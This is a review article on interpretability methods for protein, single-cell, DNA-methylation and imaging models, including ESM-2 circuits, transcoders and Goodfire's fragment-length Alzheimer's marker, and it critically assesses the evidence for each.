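*Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, a 2025 preprint by Nainani, Reimer and colleagues, studies how ESM-2 predicts which residues touch in the folded protein. It starts from a behaviour reported by Zhang and colleagues, who tested the model on pairs of segments that lie far apart in the sequence but touch in the folded protein. With much of the rest of the sequence hidden, the model finds almost none of the contacts. As neighbouring residues are revealed a few at a time, its score stays low until enough are visible, then jumps. In the enzyme MetXA, two more residues raised the score from 0.02 to 0.58. In TOP2, an enzyme that untangles DNA, four more raised it from 0.06 to 0.86. Because the inputs before and after the jump are nearly identical, it is easier to find the internal differences that cause it.

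The group used SAEs that Adams and colleagues had trained on eight of the model's layers, which gave about 13 million combinations of a feature and a residue. For each combination, they put the value from the failed run into the successful run and measured how far the score fell. They then looked for the smallest set of the most important combinations that preserved 70% of the successful score when all the others were set to their failed-run values. This took 2,401 combinations for MetXA and 1,801 for TOP2, or 0.022% and 0.015% of the total. These percentages exaggerate how compact the circuits are, because an SAE leaves most features at zero at most residues, and swapping one zero for another changes nothing.

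Thousands of combinations are still too many to inspect by hand, so Nainani and colleagues also searched one layer at a time, leaving the other layers intact. This gave an average of about 60 combinations per layer. In layer 4 they found features for short sequence patterns, or motifs. One activates two residues before an isoleucine, and in MetXA it activated at position 131 only when the isoleucine at position 133 became visible. In later layers they found features for whole domains. They proposed that the motif features gate the domain features, so the model recognises a domain only after detecting certain motifs.

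To test a link, they set a motif feature to its value from the failed run and recorded the value that a later domain feature then took. They then reran the model, changing only the domain feature to that value, and measured the loss in contact recovery. Nearly all the domain features had a strong link from at least one motif feature. But only 28 of the 316 strongest links in MetXA, and 39 of 244 in TOP2, joined two features with clear labels. The gating account may therefore be correct but describe only a small part of the computation.

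The labels mostly held up on a larger sample of proteins. Nainani and colleagues measured them with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen protein with the domain scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the detailed results, 17 of the 23 domain labels scored above 0.95 (the abstract gives 18). In MetXA, though, features for domains that the protein is not known to contain mattered more than the feature for its own domain. At layer 8, removing them eliminated 38% of the score that the features had to account for, against 9.5% for the feature for MetXA's own domain. The group suggests that the model cross-checks related folds. Another possibility is that these features respond to a property broader than their labels, and that MetXA has this property.

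The SAEs also miss a good deal of the information that the model uses. The researchers left in place the part of each activation that the SAE could not rebuild, called the error node, which nobody has interpreted. At layer 8 of MetXA, the error node alone gave a score of 0.255 against a target of 0.40. At the same layer of TOP2, it gave 0.59 against a target of 0.60, so they left that layer out.

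### Transcoders

Patching SAE features can show that one feature affects another, but not how. All the models in this section are built from transformer layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, then a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP, processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running total that passes to the next layer. The MLP combines its inputs nonlinearly, so the effect of one feature depends on which others are active.

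A transcoder is a sparse replacement for an MLP. Like an SAE, it has an encoder, sparse features and a decoder, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE learns to reconstruct its own input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders to trace circuits in language models in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024).

*DifFRACT* (2026) compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in their training target, using the image generator FLUX.1. In all six comparisons, the transcoders were about as accurate as the SAEs, or slightly more accurate, for the same number of active features. Transcoders still make errors, so *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes the difference between the real and predicted outputs as a separate error node in the circuit diagram, which shows how much remains unexplained.

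Because a transcoder's features are added together to form its output, a researcher can calculate how much one contributes to another. Suppose that feature $i$ has value $a_i$ and writes in the direction $d_i$, and that a feature $j$ in a later layer reads in the direction $e_j$. If we ignore the rescaling between layers and any route through attention, then:

$$\text{contribution of } i \text{ to } j = a_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

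If $a_i$ is 2 and the dot product is 0.5, feature $i$ adds 1 to the input of feature $j$. Only $a_i$ depends on the protein. The dot product comes from the transcoder's weights, so researchers can compute it just once for each pair of features. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that links based on weights alone can mislead, because other parts of the network depend on context. One remedy is to count pairs of features more heavily if they are often active together.

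In a chain of separate transcoders, each one's errors feed into the next. A cross-layer transcoder reduces this problem by letting a feature write directly to its own layer and every later one. The feature values $a^\ell$ at layer $\ell$ come from the activation $x^\ell$ entering that layer's MLP, as in an ordinary transcoder, but the predicted output $\hat{y}^\ell$ draws on the features of all layers up to that point:

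$$a^\ell = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}^\ell(x^\ell - b_{pre}^\ell) + b_{enc}^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} + b_{pre}^\ell$$

Because a feature can write straight to the last layer, the transcoder may compute in one step what the original model computes in two. The sparsity limit encourages this, since the shortcut needs one active feature instead of two. The resulting circuit can predict the right output but omit a step that the model actually takes.

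### ProtoMech

Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) introduced a method called ProtoMech in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, which ICML accepted for 2026, according to their research group, AMIR Lab at Georgia Tech. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on five million sequences for the smallest ESM-2 model, then replaced the model's six MLPs with it. They tested how well the resulting model could decide whether a protein belonged to a given family, and how well it could predict the function of mutated proteins in 12 sets of laboratory measurements.

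To find a circuit for each task, they ranked the features by attribution and added them in small batches until the circuit reached 70% of the original model's score or matched the transcoder with all its features. For comparison, they did the same with ordinary transcoders, one per layer.

| | Protein family (F1) | Effect of mutations (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Original ESM-2 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
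| Cross-layer transcoder, all features | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, circuit only | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Per-layer transcoders, all features | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Per-layer transcoders, circuit only | 0.49 | 0.35 |

The full cross-layer transcoder keeps about 89% of the original performance on families and 82% on mutations. The circuits keep 79% on families with an average of 150 features and 74% on mutations with an average of 167, less than 1% of the features available. The cross-layer design helps a great deal with families but only a little with mutations.

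These figures cover only the MLPs. Tsui and colleagues kept the attention outputs from a run of the intact model, so correct information entered at every layer. When they rebuilt the attention outputs from the transcoder too, errors accumulated and performance fell substantially. The scores also measure agreement with biological labels, not with ESM-2. On the families that ESM-2 handled worst, the circuits did slightly better than the model, averaging 0.43 against 0.39. Tsui and colleagues attribute this to the removal of noise, which may be right and would be useful to an engineer. But a circuit that outscores ESM-2 must give different answers on some proteins, so it does not fully explain the model.

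The individual circuits make biological sense. In the kinase circuit, a layer 1 feature for the amino acid arginine feeds a layer 3 feature for the HRD motif, a conserved part of the catalytic loop. By layer 5, separate features mark the site that binds ATP (the phosphate donor) and the flexible loop that holds ATP in place. In the circuit for proteins that bind the electron carrier NADP+, a feature for the amino acid phenylalanine feeds a feature for the fold that holds the carrier, which feeds a feature for the binding pocket.

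Tsui and colleagues also looked at how mutations change the model's circuit for GB1, a small bacterial protein that binds antibodies. Putting the bulky amino acid tryptophan at position 24, a mutation known to improve the protein, switched on a new feature for residues that face into its core. Removing the tryptophan at position 43, a harmful mutation, switched off two tryptophan features and weakened a feature for contacts between water-avoiding residues. The tryptophan features had to switch off once that tryptophan was gone, but the weaker contact feature suggests that the model links position 43 to the stability of the core.

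The group then amplified the features in the circuits to design new variants with at most five mutations. A separate network, trained on the laboratory measurements, scored the variants. For the best tenth of variants, the cross-layer circuits beat the per-layer ones on five of seven proteins, and both beat random mutations and an older steering method. The per-layer circuits did clearly better on green fluorescent protein. No one made these variants in a laboratory, so the scores are only the network's predictions.

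The transcoder's size limits how far the method can scale. The transcoder has 28 million parameters, 3.5 times as many as the model it is used to explain, and the number of decoder tables grows with the square of the number of layers. Six layers need 21 tables, and the 80 layers of Biohub's largest ESMC model would need 3,240.

### Models that fold several molecules together

Structure predictors such as Boltz-2, which can fold a protein together with a small drug-like molecule, are hard to study with SAEs because they have an activation for every pair of positions as well as one for each residue or atom. A complex with 500 positions has 250,000 pair activations. An SAE trained on these would produce an unmanageable number of features, and a feature spread across both kinds of activation would be hard to spot.

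In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) compress the table of pairs into a short summary of how each position interacts with the others. They join this summary to the position's own activation and train an SAE to rebuild both the single and the pair activations from one shared set of features. At the better of the two layers they tested, 29% of the UniProt concepts had a matching feature with an $F_1$ of at least 0.5, or 53% with a more generous definition of recall. For neurons in ESM-2, the figures were 0.8% and 20%. The two sets of results differ in both model and method, so comparing them does not show how much the pair activations contribute.

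Migliorini and colleagues then used 291 of the 16,384 features to estimate the binding strength that Boltz-2 predicts for each molecule, and explained about half of the variation in those predictions. Most of the ten most influential features at each layer fire on the small molecule, where there are few annotations to compare them with, and the group could not name them. Researchers could use PairSAE's features to build a circuit for binding, but the group has not yet traced one.

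### Reading gene regulation from attention

Single-cell models learn from measurements of how active each gene is in individual cells. Geneformer and scGPT, the two best known, treat a cell roughly as a sentence and its genes as words, and they learn to predict hidden values. Biologists hoped that predicting these values would require a model to learn how genes control one another. Some genes code for transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down, and a map of these relationships is called a gene regulatory network. Mapping one by experiment is slow because researchers must disturb each regulator and measure what changes.

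For each gene, an attention head in a single-cell model computes weights that determine how much information the head takes from every other gene. These weights already form a table of links between genes, and in protein models the strongest links often join residues that touch. The groups that built Geneformer and scGPT both promoted attention as a way to infer gene networks, and later studies used it for that purpose without much checking. But the expression of two genes can rise and fall together without either controlling the other, for example because a third gene controls both. If attention merely follows this co-expression, the inferred network would be plausible but misleading.

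*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this against an experiment that turned down genes one at a time in a leukaemia cell line and measured the effect on the others. It scored each method by how well it picked out the genes that changed. Geneformer's attention had an AUROC of 0.704, and the correlation between genes had 0.703. Both did worse than statistics that ignore which gene was turned down. Each gene's variance (how much its activity differs between cells) scored 0.881 by itself. Some genes probably respond to almost any disturbance, and their variance identifies them.

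Kendiukhov also tested whether attention added anything to these simple statistics. Three statistics for each gene gave an AUROC of 0.895 across about 560,000 pairs of genes, and adding attention lowered it by 0.0004. Attention also added nothing when he compared genes that changed with unchanged genes of similar activity and variance. In a line of retinal cells, attention did better than correlation (0.748 against 0.658), but variance did better than both (0.866). When experimenters turned genes up in the leukaemia cells, attention did worse than correlation.

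Kendiukhov did find biological information in attention. Early layers reflect which proteins bind to each other, and late layers reflect known regulatory links. But about three quarters of the regulatory signal in attention disappeared when he removed what the genes' activity levels could explain, whereas correlation kept about nine tenths of its signal. He also notes that his benchmark is limited because turning down a regulator changes its direct targets and then the genes that those targets control. A method could therefore identify direct links correctly and still do badly at predicting everything that changes.

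His causal test is less convincing. He switched off the 50 attention heads, out of 324, whose links best matched a database of known regulation. The score fell only from 0.704 to 0.701, while switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. He concludes that the apparently regulatory heads matter less than random ones. But the starting score equals the score of the attention weights at layer 13. If he read the score from that layer, changes to later layers could not have affected it, which would explain why switching off every head in layer 14 left the score at exactly 0.704. He checked that the changes altered the model's activations and outputs, but they could do so without altering layer 13.

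### Predicting what happens when a gene is switched off

A model that had learned gene regulation should be able to predict how a cell responds when a gene is disturbed. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, cite three benchmark papers that found single-cell models do not consistently beat simpler baselines at this task. They saw something similar in a simulation of 128 genes whose regulation they had specified. A predictor built on scGPT had a larger error over all genes (0.855) than a baseline that always predicted the average of the disturbed cells (0.606). It did better on the broad pattern, identifying which gene had been disturbed and capturing the direction of the main changes.

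The models do use sensible evidence for an easier task, identifying a cell's type. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used attribution to trace each prediction back to the input genes. The most influential genes matched known marker genes much better than the most active genes did. For closely related types of blood cell, the match was also better when the prediction was correct. The researchers chose attribution over attention because attention covers only one step of the computation and may not reflect what drives the output.

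Researchers disagree about what to conclude from the weak perturbation results. Posner and colleagues take them as a sign that the models never learned the mechanisms, in which case better interpretability tools would not help. Kendiukhov has continued to look for regulatory signal elsewhere in the models.

### Looking beyond raw attention

Averaging attention over many kinds of cell may lose part of the signal, since a regulatory link can exist in one state and not in another. When Kendiukhov grouped brain cells by state and scored the links within each group first, he recovered up to 1.85 times as many known links by his main measure. He also suggests that the useful computation lies in the MLPs and in the values that attention passes along, rather than in the weights that determine where those values go. His evidence is mostly that the attention weights failed. When he switched off the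 MLPs in layers 13 to 15, the score again stayed at exactly 0.704, possibly because he again read it too early in the network.

In *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026), Kendiukhov summarises two of his other studies. In the first, he used SAEs to find over 107,000 interpretable features in Geneformer and scGPT, many of them organised by biological pathway. However, only 6.2% of the transcription factors he tested produced a response specific to their known targets. In the second, he traced causal links between features. Most of these links were inhibitory in both models, and about 53% were biologically coherent. An inhibitory link need not mean that one gene represses another, since a network can also use inhibition to cancel competing signals. The circuit maps therefore describe how the models compute but are only weakly connected to real gene regulation. Exhaustive maps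 can also include highly connected features that match nothing in the databases, and these are as ambiguous as the unlabelled features in protein models.

### An algorithm copied out of scGPT

Kendiukhov's most ambitious result concerns how stem cells develop into red blood cells, several kinds of white blood cell and other branches. An automated search by two AI agents, one proposing analyses and the other trying to reject them, tested dozens of possible structures inside scGPT. The first to pass every check was a map that places blood cells in roughly the order they develop. Kendiukhov then took over the analysis and tried to turn the map into a program that works without the rest of scGPT.

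The program has three stages. The first uses tables of weights from scGPT's attention heads, 1,200 rows by 1,200 columns, which determine the values that attention passes along. Kendiukhov averaged these tables over the early, middle and late layers and left them unchanged. For a cell with gene values $x$, the program calculates how the result shifts between the three:

$$f(x) = \big[\,xA_{early} - xA_{mid}\;;\; xA_{mid} - xA_{late}\,\big]$$

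This gives 2,400 numbers. In the second stage, a small trained adaptor reduces them to ten. It is trained to make the distances between cells match the number of developmental steps between their types in a standard classification. The third stage is a simple readout that identifies the cell's type or its position along the path of development.

The adaptor therefore learns the known order of development from labels, and scGPT supplies the numbers that make this order easier to learn. To see how much scGPT contributes, Kendiukhov trained a small network directly on gene activity. This network was better than the extracted program at identifying the stage of development but worse at separating similar cells. The extracted program had a modest advantage in telling two kinds of T cell apart, with an AUROC of 0.856 against 0.828.

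He also compared the program with established tools on cells from held-out donors. The program's ordering of cells by development had an absolute correlation of 0.439 with the known order, compared with 0.331 for Palantir, the next best tool. Classification results were mixed, with Palantir and a similar tool leading on some measures and raw gene activity leading on another. The method also failed on a small set of lung cells, where the map did not preserve which cells were close to one another.

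The main practical gain from the extracted program is speed. It completed a set of evaluations in about 3.4 minutes, 34.5 times faster than a standard probe, a three-layer network trained on scGPT's own cell representations, which took about 118 minutes. The program was also significantly better on six of eight classification measures. Kendiukhov reports that it has about 1,000 times fewer trainable parameters than the probe, which has 172,000. This count seems to cover only the final readout, because an adaptor that turns 2,400 numbers into ten needs about 24,000 weights of its own. The count also leaves out the frozen tables, which take up 17.5 megabytes. Using a single attention head reduces them to 5.9 megabytes with no significant loss, and further compression reduces them to 0.73.

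The compact version is easier to inspect. Four factors account for 66.2% of the effect of removing its parts, and each corresponds to genes typical of one branch of blood cells, such as T cells or monocytes. Biologists already knew about these branches, so the program is a useful tool built from scGPT's weights rather than a discovery about blood.

### What other groups have reproduced

Several groups have independently found that single-cell models do not reliably beat simple baselines at predicting the effects of disturbing genes. This is the best-replicated result in this area. The comparison of attention with co-expression covers two models and several kinds of cell, but all of that work is Kendiukhov's, as are the circuit maps and the blood-cell program. No outside group appears to have repeated the last two.

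More than one group has found evidence for the protein circuits, although nobody seems to have rerun another group's circuit. Nainani and colleagues reproduced the jump in contact prediction that Zhang and colleagues had reported. Nainani's motif features also fit *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, which used a different method and concluded that ESM-2 predicts contacts by storing motifs of touching residues. Like Tsui and colleagues, Nainani and colleagues found that simple patterns come before larger structures, but they studied a version of ESM-2 about 80 times the size. *Induction Meets Biology* found a two-stage mechanism for a different task, detecting repeated segments in proteins.

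*Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* (Tsui, Deinzer and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, extended the transcoder method to another model, ProGen3, which generates new proteins.

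## From a model's internal signal to a testable disease marker

A signal inside a model is most useful to a doctor when it leads to a biomarker, a measurable sign of a disease, that she can measure without the model. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, describes a case that comes close to this. Goodfire worked with Prima Mente, a company that uses AI to study brain diseases, on Pleiades, a model that helps detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. The researchers traced the model's predictions to the lengths of the fragments, built a much simpler classifier from fragment lengths alone, and tested it on a second group of people.

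### What DNA fragments in blood can reveal

When a cell dies, enzymes cut up its DNA, and some of the pieces, called cell-free DNA, enter the bloodstream. Most cell-free DNA comes from white blood cells, but dying cells in other organs contribute too. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives its half-life as 15 to 30 minutes, so a blood sample reflects very recent cell death.

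The fragments have characteristic lengths because of how DNA is packed in the nucleus. It winds around protein spools to form nucleosomes, and enzymes cut it most easily where it is exposed. Each spool holds about 147 base pairs, the paired letters of the double helix. Adding a short linking stretch brings the length to about 167, close to the most common length in blood. A shorter fragment suggests that enzymes have cut into DNA that a spool would normally protect. Cancer researchers already study these patterns because several kinds of tumour raise the share of short fragments.

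The other clue is methylation. Cells attach chemical tags called methyl groups to some of the cytosines (the letter C) in their DNA, which affects how active nearby genes are without changing the sequence. The pattern of tags differs between cell types, so a fragment's methylation helps identify the type of cell that released it. Earlier studies had linked Alzheimer's disease to changes in methylation, and Goodfire expected Pleiades to rely mainly on methylation.

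### From a blood sample to a prediction

Pleiades learned from 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA. Each token is either a DNA letter or a methyl group. The model first learned to predict the next token and then to reconstruct sequences. The preprint *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes three sizes of the model. Goodfire studied the largest, which has 7 billion parameters.

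Prima Mente trained a disease classifier on top of Pleiades, using blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex. The samples contained over 30 billion DNA fragments. Prima Mente kept those from regions of the genome where methylation differs between the cell types relevant to the disease. A second network then combined the Pleiades activations for all the fragments in each region into a summary of that region, combined the region summaries into a summary of the person, and used this to predict the diagnosis.

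### Finding the signal

Goodfire started with probes on the last layer of Pleiades, which feeds the disease classifier. The probes recovered a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its position in the genome less well. The model's encoding of length is unsurprising, since a network that reads a fragment letter by letter can keep a rough count. The probes did not show whether the classifier used methylation or length.

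The researchers therefore trained an SAE on the same layer, using cell-free DNA from the model's original training data, and applied gradient attribution to its features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

This step depends on a single attribution method. Azevedo, Cosentino and colleagues (2026), who study language models for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, report that attribution methods disagree considerably. A direct test would be to remove the nine features and measure how much worse the classifier performs. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, a page for prospective customers, mentions removing the main signals to look for subtler ones but gives no results.

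Goodfire also compressed the activations to three dimensions with principal component analysis and found that fragments lie along a smooth U-shaped curve, ordered by length. An SAE can cover a curve only with several directions, which may explain why it found nine features for length alone. The nine did vary in how specifically they responded to length.

The researchers then measured how sharply the curve bends at each length, reasoning that the model may represent some lengths more precisely than others. They describe the result inconsistently, reporting a minimum of curvature around 167 base pairs in the results but peaks at 147 and 167 in the discussion. The curve still suggested which ranges of length to measure in the next step.

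### A classifier built from lengths

If the model relies on fragment length, a classifier given only fragment lengths should also be able to detect the disease. Researchers can test this with a proxy model, a simple model built from measurable variables. Goodfire computed seven measures of length, such as the median and the share of fragments below a certain size, in each of 354 genome regions associated with four cell types. That gave 2,478 candidate measures for each person.

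Laboratories and sequencing runs can shift all the fragment lengths in a sample, so the researchers replaced each region's value with its rank among the same person's regions. If 9%, 12% and 15% of the fragments in three regions are short, the regions rank 1, 2 and 3, and those ranks stay the same if a processing fault doubles all three percentages. The classifier can therefore use only which regions have shorter fragments than the person's other regions, not whether the person's fragments are short overall.

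With 2,478 measures and 81 people, many measures will separate patients from controls by luck. Goodfire drew 100 bootstrap samples, each a random selection from the same 81 people in which some appear more than once and others not at all. It selected the most useful measures in each sample and kept the 11 that it had selected at least 90 times. This procedure removes measures that depend on a few unusual people, but not those that separate patients from controls across all 81 people by luck or because of an artefact. Only testing new people can expose those.

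The eleven measures went into a logistic regression, which multiplies each measure $x_i$ by a fitted weight $\beta_i$ and turns the sum into a probability of disease:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_{11} x_{11})}}$$

A person can read this classifier directly. Its measures come from all four cell types, including neural and immune cells, and the most common kind is the share of fragments shorter than one nucleosome spool. Some of the regions lie within 10,000 base pairs of known risk genes for Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire cautions that nobody has confirmed that these regions control the genes or have a causal role in the disease.

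### What an AUROC of 0.78 means

The test group was 25 people from OPTIMA, a separate Oxford project on memory and ageing. They differed from the training group in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis, and there may also have been differences in how the samples were collected and sequenced. Goodfire reports results as AUROCs, the measure that Kendiukhov used for gene networks. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of patients that a test catches against the share of healthy people it wrongly flags, as the threshold for a positive result moves from strict to lenient. Researchers can calculate it by counting pairs:

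$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{\text{patient–control pairs in which the patient scores higher}}{\text{all patient–control pairs}}$$

A tied pair counts as half. If three patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two controls score 0.6 and 0.2, the patient has the higher score in five of the six patient-control pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

Other researchers had proposed measures of methylation, such as the average rate in a region, and methylation-based estimates of how much of the DNA came from each type of cell. Goodfire ran the same selection procedure on both.

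| Measures in the classifier | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell-type estimates | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell-type estimates | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

How often a positive result is correct depends on how common the disease is, which an AUROC does not take into account. A test with an AUROC of 0.78 might catch about 70% of patients and wrongly flag about 30% of healthy people. If half the people in a study are patients, about 70% of the test's positive results would be right. But only about one in nine people over 65 has Alzheimer's disease. Among 900 people in that age group, the test would correctly flag 70 of the 100 patients and wrongly flag 240 of the 800 others, so about 23% of its positive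 results would be right.

### Does fragment length generalise better?

Goodfire claims that fragment length generalises better than the older kinds of marker. The interval for length lies above 0.5, which is some evidence that length carries a signal in the new group. The evidence that it beats methylation is weaker, because the two intervals overlap widely. Their widths imply standard errors of about 0.10 for length and 0.13 for methylation. If the two scores were independent, the gap of 0.23 between them would have a standard error of about 0.16, too large to rule out that they perform equally well. Both scores come from the same 25 people, so a paired comparison might give a firmer answer, but Goodfire reports only the separate intervals. Adding the other measures raises the score from 0.78 to 0.84, which is a smaller difference still.

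In a group this small, one person can noticeably change any score. For example, 12 patients and 13 controls would form 156 patient-control pairs. If one patient moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUROC would fall by 13/156, or about 0.08.

The low methylation score also applies to Goodfire's summary measures, not to methylation tests in general. *Circulating Cell-Free DNA Methylation Profiles Enable Disease-Specific Detection* used a more detailed approach, with a methylation atlas of six neural cell types, and applied its classifiers to 219 plasma samples. However, *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* (Macías, Alba-Linares and colleagues, 2025) compared methylation across the genome in 33 patients and 30 controls and found no single position that differed significantly after correcting for the number of tests, which is consistent with a weak signal.

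Liu and colleagues note that fragments with little methylation are generally shorter than heavily methylated ones. A length classifier could therefore detect changes in methylation indirectly, perhaps more reliably than Goodfire's methylation measures did.

Goodfire's final Alzheimer's classifier had an AUROC of 0.51 (interval 0.41 to 0.62) on a Parkinson's disease data set. The company takes this as a sign that the marker could help to tell the two diseases apart. The result is evidence against the marker being a general signal of brain degeneration, but a classifier that failed to transfer to a new data set would also score about 0.5. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the classifier still detects Alzheimer's patients in samples from the same source as the Parkinson's data.

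Conditions other than Parkinson's disease could also confound a classifier for Alzheimer's disease. *The fragmentomic property of plasma cell-free DNA enables the non-invasive detection* found that, among people with diabetes, long fragments made up a median of 4.0% of the DNA in those with kidney damage and 5.2% in those without. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* reports changes after stroke. Diabetic kidney disease and stroke are both common in old age, so the classifier needs testing on people who have them.

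### The disease or the blood sample?

Goodfire itself raises the most serious doubt, that length might predict the diagnosis only because it correlates with some other factor, such as the data collection method.

Sample handling is an obvious candidate. If blood stands too long before processing, or if cells burst in the tube, white blood cells release their DNA into the sample. Markus, Contente-Cuomo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis*, extracted DNA from a single pool of plasma with seven commercial kits and got significantly different fragment sizes. In 219 clinical samples, short fragments made up a median of 82.5% of the DNA in archived samples and 91.1% in those processed immediately. Careful handling can control the problem, though, as three collection protocols gave no significant difference in blood from 23 healthy volunteers.

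Berman, Erdman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-read sequencing identifies aberrant fragmentation patterns linked to elevated cell-free DNA levels*, separated some of these effects by size. Delayed processing produced fragments of 1,000 to 4,000 base pairs, and burst cells produced fragments longer than 7,500. The short fragments in their cancer samples were not artefacts, which is mildly reassuring for the Alzheimer's classifier because it relies mostly on short fragments. But much of the short DNA came from blood cells rather than tumours, which Berman and colleagues interpret as inflammation or another whole-body response. Short fragments in Alzheimer's patients could likewise be real but have little to do with the brain.

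Even a meal can change the mix of fragment lengths. Liu and colleagues describe a study of healthy people in which the share of short fragments rose significantly 30 minutes after eating and fell again after two hours. If patients came to a clinic in the morning and volunteers came after lunch, their fragments could differ just because of when they had eaten.

Sample handling can create a false marker only if it differs between patients and controls. Matching by age and sex does not remove such a difference, and Goodfire's ranking step removes only shifts that affect all regions equally. White blood cells that burst in the tube might change some regions more than others, because DNA from immune cells has its own pattern of spools and methylation. The result on the OPTIMA group makes a handling artefact less likely, because one peculiar to the first study would probably not carry over. But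 both groups are from Oxford and may have shared some procedures.

Other groups' measurements of DNA fragment length in Alzheimer's disease disagree. Macías and colleagues found a median length of 167 base pairs in 35 patients and 165 in 35 controls, a difference that could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues cite a small exploratory study in which patients had significantly less DNA at the peaks near 166 and 500 base pairs. Neither result tests Goodfire's classifier, which compares regions within a person, and the median could stay the same while the regions change. The exploratory study shows that Goodfire was not the first to connect fragment size with Alzheimer's disease.

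### Claims and evidence since January

In its research post, Goodfire calls the work an early proof of concept based on small data sets and a limited population. But on its *Life Sciences* page, it calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The cautious description fits the evidence better.

The two companies have said that larger tests are under way and that they will publish the results, but neither appears to have published any by October 2026. No outside group appears to have rerun the classifier or published a detailed critique of it. The abstract of a later paper on Pleiades at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, mentions several tasks with cell-free DNA but no result on Alzheimer's disease.

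The closest thing to independent support comes from a much larger study that used a different method. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, which describes a data set from 1,446 people, states that fragment patterns detected Alzheimer's disease in a set of 645 ageing people, but gives no accuracy figure. Annapragada, Foda and colleagues (2026) appear to use much of the same data in *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*, since the two papers' cohorts are almost identical in size. Their abstract describes a test for liver disease, a predictor of survival and fragment changes in many other conditions, but no test for Alzheimer's disease.

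Prima Mente is running a clinical study of Pleiades at 15 sites in the United Kingdom, according to GEN, a biotechnology magazine. GEN also reports that the model detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with a success rate of 89%, or 97% when combined with protein markers. The magazine does not define this rate, and the figures are for the whole model, not for the classifier built on lengths.

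Any new marker also has to compete with existing blood tests. Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, reported that an automated test for p-tau217, a protein associated with the disease, identified patients with over 92% accuracy at four centres in three countries. Accuracy and AUROC are different measures, but a fragment test with an AUROC of 0.78 would probably be useful only as an addition to a protein test.

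### Models that recognise the hospital

In radiology, researchers found an artefact by looking inside a model. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems for their 2018 paper, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. The network scored an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from a third.

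To find out why, they trained a network to identify the hospital system from the X-ray, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. They then used its activations to draw heat maps of the image regions that influenced its answer, and the corners stood out. In some images the network had picked up a metal marker that technicians place beside the patient.

This gave the pneumonia model a shortcut, because about 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia and only about 1% of those from the other. Zech and colleagues calculated that sorting the pooled images by hospital system, without looking at any lungs, would give an AUROC of 0.861. Sorting by hospital system is also a proxy model, built from the suspected artefact instead of the suspected biology. Prima Mente could run the same kind of check by testing how well the clinic, the time between drawing and freezing the blood, or the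 patient's last meal predicts the diagnosis.

Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, suggest another safeguard for medical imaging. They argue that an explanation is more likely to reflect the disease itself if several independent models consistently produce it. The models need independent data as well as separate training, because two networks trained on the same pooled X-rays could both learn to recognise the hospital, and two models trained on the same 81 blood samples could share an artefact.

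## Interpreting models of the brain

Neuroscientists use mechanistic interpretability in two ways. One is to train a network on recordings of brain activity and study how it works internally, much as biologists do with protein models. The other is to take an existing network trained on pictures or text and test whether its features predict how a brain responds to the same material. Much of this is familiar to neuroscientists because interpretability researchers took several of their main ideas from neuroscience.

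### What interpretability borrowed

The SAE developed from a theory of vision. Many cells in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, respond to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field offered an explanation in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images*. Their program learned a set of small patterns from photographs of natural scenes, so that adding a few of them together would rebuild any patch of a photograph. Training balanced the error in the rebuilt patch against a penalty for using many patterns at once, as SAE training does. Most of the learned patterns were small, slanted edges like those the cells respond to, although the program had no built-in information about edges.

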